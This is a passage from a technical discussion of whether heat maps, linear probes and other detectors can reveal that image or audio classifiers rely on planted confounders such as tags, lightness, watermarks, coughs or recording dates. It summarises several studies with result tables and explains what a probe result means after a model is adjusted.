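Planting a confounder in the training data allows a more direct check. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and pictures of dogs. In some training sets, one class had a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They classed a network as relying on the artefact if adding it switched more than 85 percent of predictions to that class, and as normal if no artefact switched more than 10 percent.

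They then made heat maps of pictures with the tag and compared them with an ideal map that marks only the tag. In this table, a score of 1 means identical, and they regard any score above 0.75 as highly similar.

| Heat-map method | Hands, relies on tag | Hands, normal | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
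| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag whether or not the network relies on it. For the dog pictures, an adjustment that turned the tag-reliant network into the normal one would hardly change the similarity, and with the gradient method would even increase it. For the hand X-rays, the similarity would fall, but to a level that still looks suspicious.

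None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on background blur, which is closer to a capture condition than a tag is.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For classifiers that relied on an artefact, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only predictions and 3 among people who saw SmoothGrad heat maps, even if the researchers had warned them about possible artefacts. The maps made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the faulty classifiers.

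### Conditions that cover the whole picture

Light, colour cast and sensor noise affect every part of a picture, so no region stands out. Imagine a model whose score is the average brightness of a cauliflower picture. Every pixel has the same influence, so a map of the model's sensitivity to each pixel is uniformly grey. Grad-CAM could be more misleading, because if one of the network's grids records local brightness, the map will be a coarse copy of the bright areas, such as sunlit leaves. Someone checking the share of relevance on the plant would then wrongly conclude that the model relies on the plant itself.

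Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this problem with 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In the confounded training set, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced set, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. In the baseline set, all pictures had a similar range of lightness. They trained networks on each set and tested them on all three kinds of data:

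| Training data | AUC, confounded test | AUC, balanced test | AUC, baseline test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.968 | 0.643 | 0.870 |
| Balanced | 0.892 | 0.891 | 0.896 |
| Baseline | 0.875 | 0.877 | 0.898 |

The networks trained on confounded data clearly relied on lightness. Highlighting regions of a picture could not show this, so Clark and colleagues stored each picture as separate values for hue, lightness and saturation, and measured the share of importance that five heat-map methods assigned to lightness. With four of the methods, this share was higher for bright pictures and lower for dark ones, however they had trained the network. Overall, the training data made no notable difference to the share. An adjustment that turned the confounded network into the balanced one would therefore leave the heat maps looking much the same, even though it would raise the AUC on balanced data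 from 0.64 to 0.89.

A second experiment, with a translucent watermark on pictures of cats and dogs, suggests why. The watermark was on 80 percent of dogs and 20 percent of cats in the confounded data, on half of each in the balanced data, and on none in the baseline data. In test pictures with the watermark, even networks trained without watermarks gave its area about twice the average importance. The presence of the watermark accounted for 45 to 67 percent of the variation in importance, while the difference between confounded and balanced training data accounted for only 2 or 3 percent.

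Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mainly respond to whatever stands out in the test picture. When they reversed the colour code so that dark pixels had high values, two methods gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it, and a third did so for two of the three kinds of network. Such methods typically multiply a pixel's value by the network's sensitivity to it, so a pixel with value 0 gets no importance however much it matters.

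These results cover one common type of network and five methods at their default settings, not including Grad-CAM. One exception was deconvolution, which gave lightness slightly more importance in darkened and brightened pictures only when the network had learned from confounded data, as it should. But someone with a real dataset wouldn't know in advance which method to trust.

Heat maps may still contain more information than people can see. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) found them very effective for distinguishing models that rely on an artefact from those that don't, even when the pictures lacked the artefact and the maps showed no visible sign of it. To detect reliance on recording date this way, researchers would presumably need example models whose reliance on the date was already known, which they could build with planted confounders.

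### A cough at a known moment

Heat maps are more useful when an artefact has a specific location. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) took recordings of emotional speech and added a cough at a random moment to every "happy" recording and to no others. The AUC for recognising happiness rose from 0.761 to 0.943.

One method divides a recording into segments of a tenth of a second. It makes about 3,000 copies with different segments silenced or replaced by noise, and records the model's score for each copy. A simpler model then learns to predict the scores from the list of masked segments, which shows how much each segment affects the score. On a task where the model had to detect the word "little", the most important segments matched the position of the word almost perfectly.

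Bolaños and colleagues took a "happy" recording with a cough and compared the importance curves of a model trained with the coughs and one trained without them. The same comparison could test an adjustment. If the adjustment worked, the importance of the cough should fall to its level in the model trained without the coughs, which never learned the link. Because the method needs only the model's output on altered recordings, it also works for adjustments that apply a rule to the output.

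Silencing one segment of a recording at a time would not show that a model relies on a constant hum from the equipment. The hum would remain in all the other segments, so no single segment would seem important. Traces of the recording date are usually spread throughout a recording, like the hum, rather than confined to one segment, like a cough. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) mentions a related difficulty with chest X-rays, where the wires of a heart monitor can reveal that a patient is under observation but lie in a different place each time.

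### Reading the date from internal features

Probes can detect the recording date even when the evidence for it isn't confined to one part of the picture. They are usually linear classifiers, which calculate a weighted sum of one layer's features for each date and pick the date with the highest sum.

A probe's accuracy means little without controls. With four equally common dates, random guessing is right 25 percent of the time. But in the invented field where 10, 30, 70 and 90 percent of the plants are ripe on the four days, guessing the last day for every ripe plant and the first day for every unripe one is right 45 percent of the time. A probe could therefore reach 45 percent on a network that stored nothing except ripeness.

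Researchers can remove this advantage by training and testing the probe separately on ripe and unripe plants, with equal numbers from each date, so that chance is again 25 percent. They should also keep all pictures of a plant together in either the training set or the test set. They need to test on new pictures because a linear probe with 512 features can usually fit even random dates perfectly on 400 training pictures. Repeating the procedure with shuffled dates shows what accuracy to expect when the features are unrelated to the dates.

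Even then, a probe may read the date from the plant's growth.

Ramos and colleagues dealt with a similar problem when they tested whether 47 networks stored traces of the camera. They collected 356,459 photographs with metadata from Flickr, used equal numbers for each metadata value, and kept the photographers in the training and test sets separate. They also masked the central 90 percent of each picture. The networks could then hardly recognise its content, so the probe could not succeed by linking certain subjects with certain cameras.

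For most networks trained to match pictures with text, a probe could still tell smartphones from other cameras with more than 70 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For some, probes could also identify the level of compression, sharpening or resizing in unmasked pictures more than 80 percent of the time. Networks that learned without labels or text generally stored less of this information. Ramos and colleagues suspect this is because those networks are trained on heavily altered copies of pictures. When they trained a picture-and-text network with such copies, it did store less about cameras and processing.

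They did not probe for the date, but the same procedure would work for it. Covering the cauliflower would prevent the probe from using the plant's size, though the soil and weeds around it also change over time.

Ramos and colleagues then tested whether the stored information affects results. They photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, and used each network's features to search for the matching picture. Some networks almost always found it when the search picture and the non-matching pictures came from different types of camera. When they came from the same type, the success rate of one of these networks fell below 85 percent. This search compares features directly, without a trained head, so stored camera traces can influence it more easily than they would a classifier that had learned to ignore them.

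### Comparing several detectors

A linear probe can miss information that other methods find, so Cajas and colleagues compared 13 detectors. They look for

I(E; A | Y) > 0

where E stands for a network's features, A for an attribute such as sex or date, and Y for the label. This resembles the relevance test, but with the features in place of the prediction.

On one collection of chest X-rays, the probe flagged sex in six of seven networks but never race, while other detectors flagged race in all seven. Cajas and colleagues conclude that the networks store race in a less linear form. This is possible, but the evidence is weak because three of the detectors that flagged race also gave a false alarm every time in artificial data with nothing to find. A fourth did so once there were 512 features. On another X-ray collection, only one detector besides these four, a clustering method, flagged race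 in a network with 768 features.

The software also evaluates adjustments by running the same detectors before and after each one. This is sensible, but a count of detectors is too crude to measure progress. When Cajas and colleagues shifted some features between two groups by 0.8 standard deviations, eight of 12 detectors responded, the same number as for a shift of 2 standard deviations. So an adjustment could remove 60 percent of a large difference without changing the count. The accuracy of a well-controlled probe, with an interval for its change, would be more informative.

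A researcher can also probe for a measured proxy of the date, such as brightness. *What Fine-Tuning Changes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach to networks for prostate scans, using radiomic measures of properties such as texture and intensity.

### What a probe result means after an adjustment

Some adjustments can't change the result of a probe at all:

| Adjustment | Heat map of the network | Probe of the backbone's features |
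|---|---|---|
| Rule applied to the outputs | same | same |
| New head | can change | same |
| Fine-tuning of the backbone | can change | can change |
| Correction of the inputs | can change | can change |

The cauliflower adjustment was a rule applied to the network's output, and it left the internal features unchanged. A probe would therefore predict the recording date from those features equally well before and after the adjustment, whether or not the model's reliance on the date fell.

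A model with a new head can stop relying on the recording date even though a probe can still read the date from the network's features. Suppose a network has one feature for ripeness and one for brightness, and the base model's score is ripeness + 0.5 × brightness. If the new head gives brightness a weight of zero, the score no longer depends on it, but a probe can still read brightness perfectly from the features. In the ECG study by Mussabayeva and colleagues, too, the network whose device traces were easier to read relied on them less.

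If fine-tuning has changed the backbone, the researcher needs to train a new probe, since the old one may fail only because the same information is now encoded differently. Even a new probe can rule out only the kinds of information it is able to detect. Suppose two features are each +1 or −1 equally often, with matching signs in early pictures and opposite signs in late ones. Each feature averages zero in both groups, so a standard linear probe learns nothing about the date. But a later layer of the network could compare the signs and identify the date every time.

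A check should include a different kind of probe from the one that guided the adjustment, especially when the adjustment removes the direction that a linear probe would use. Removing that direction makes a linear probe almost certain to fail, but Cajas and colleagues point to earlier work in which features still clustered by the unwanted attribute after such a removal.

A linear probe's failure to detect the date is more meaningful at the last layer before a linear head. With unlimited data, a standard linear probe for two equally common dates fails only if every feature has the same average on both dates. The model's raw score is a weighted sum of these features, so its average is then also the same on both dates, although its spread might differ. If this holds separately for ripe and unripe plants, neither date gets higher scores on average for plants of the same ripeness.

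With limited data, a probe may miss a small difference spread over many features. ResNet18, the network in the cauliflower study, has 512 features at this layer, and the study had only 541 original training pictures. A relevance test uses only one score per picture, so it is usually the better way to find out whether the adjusted model still depends on the date. The probe is more useful to someone who wants to train a new head on the same features.
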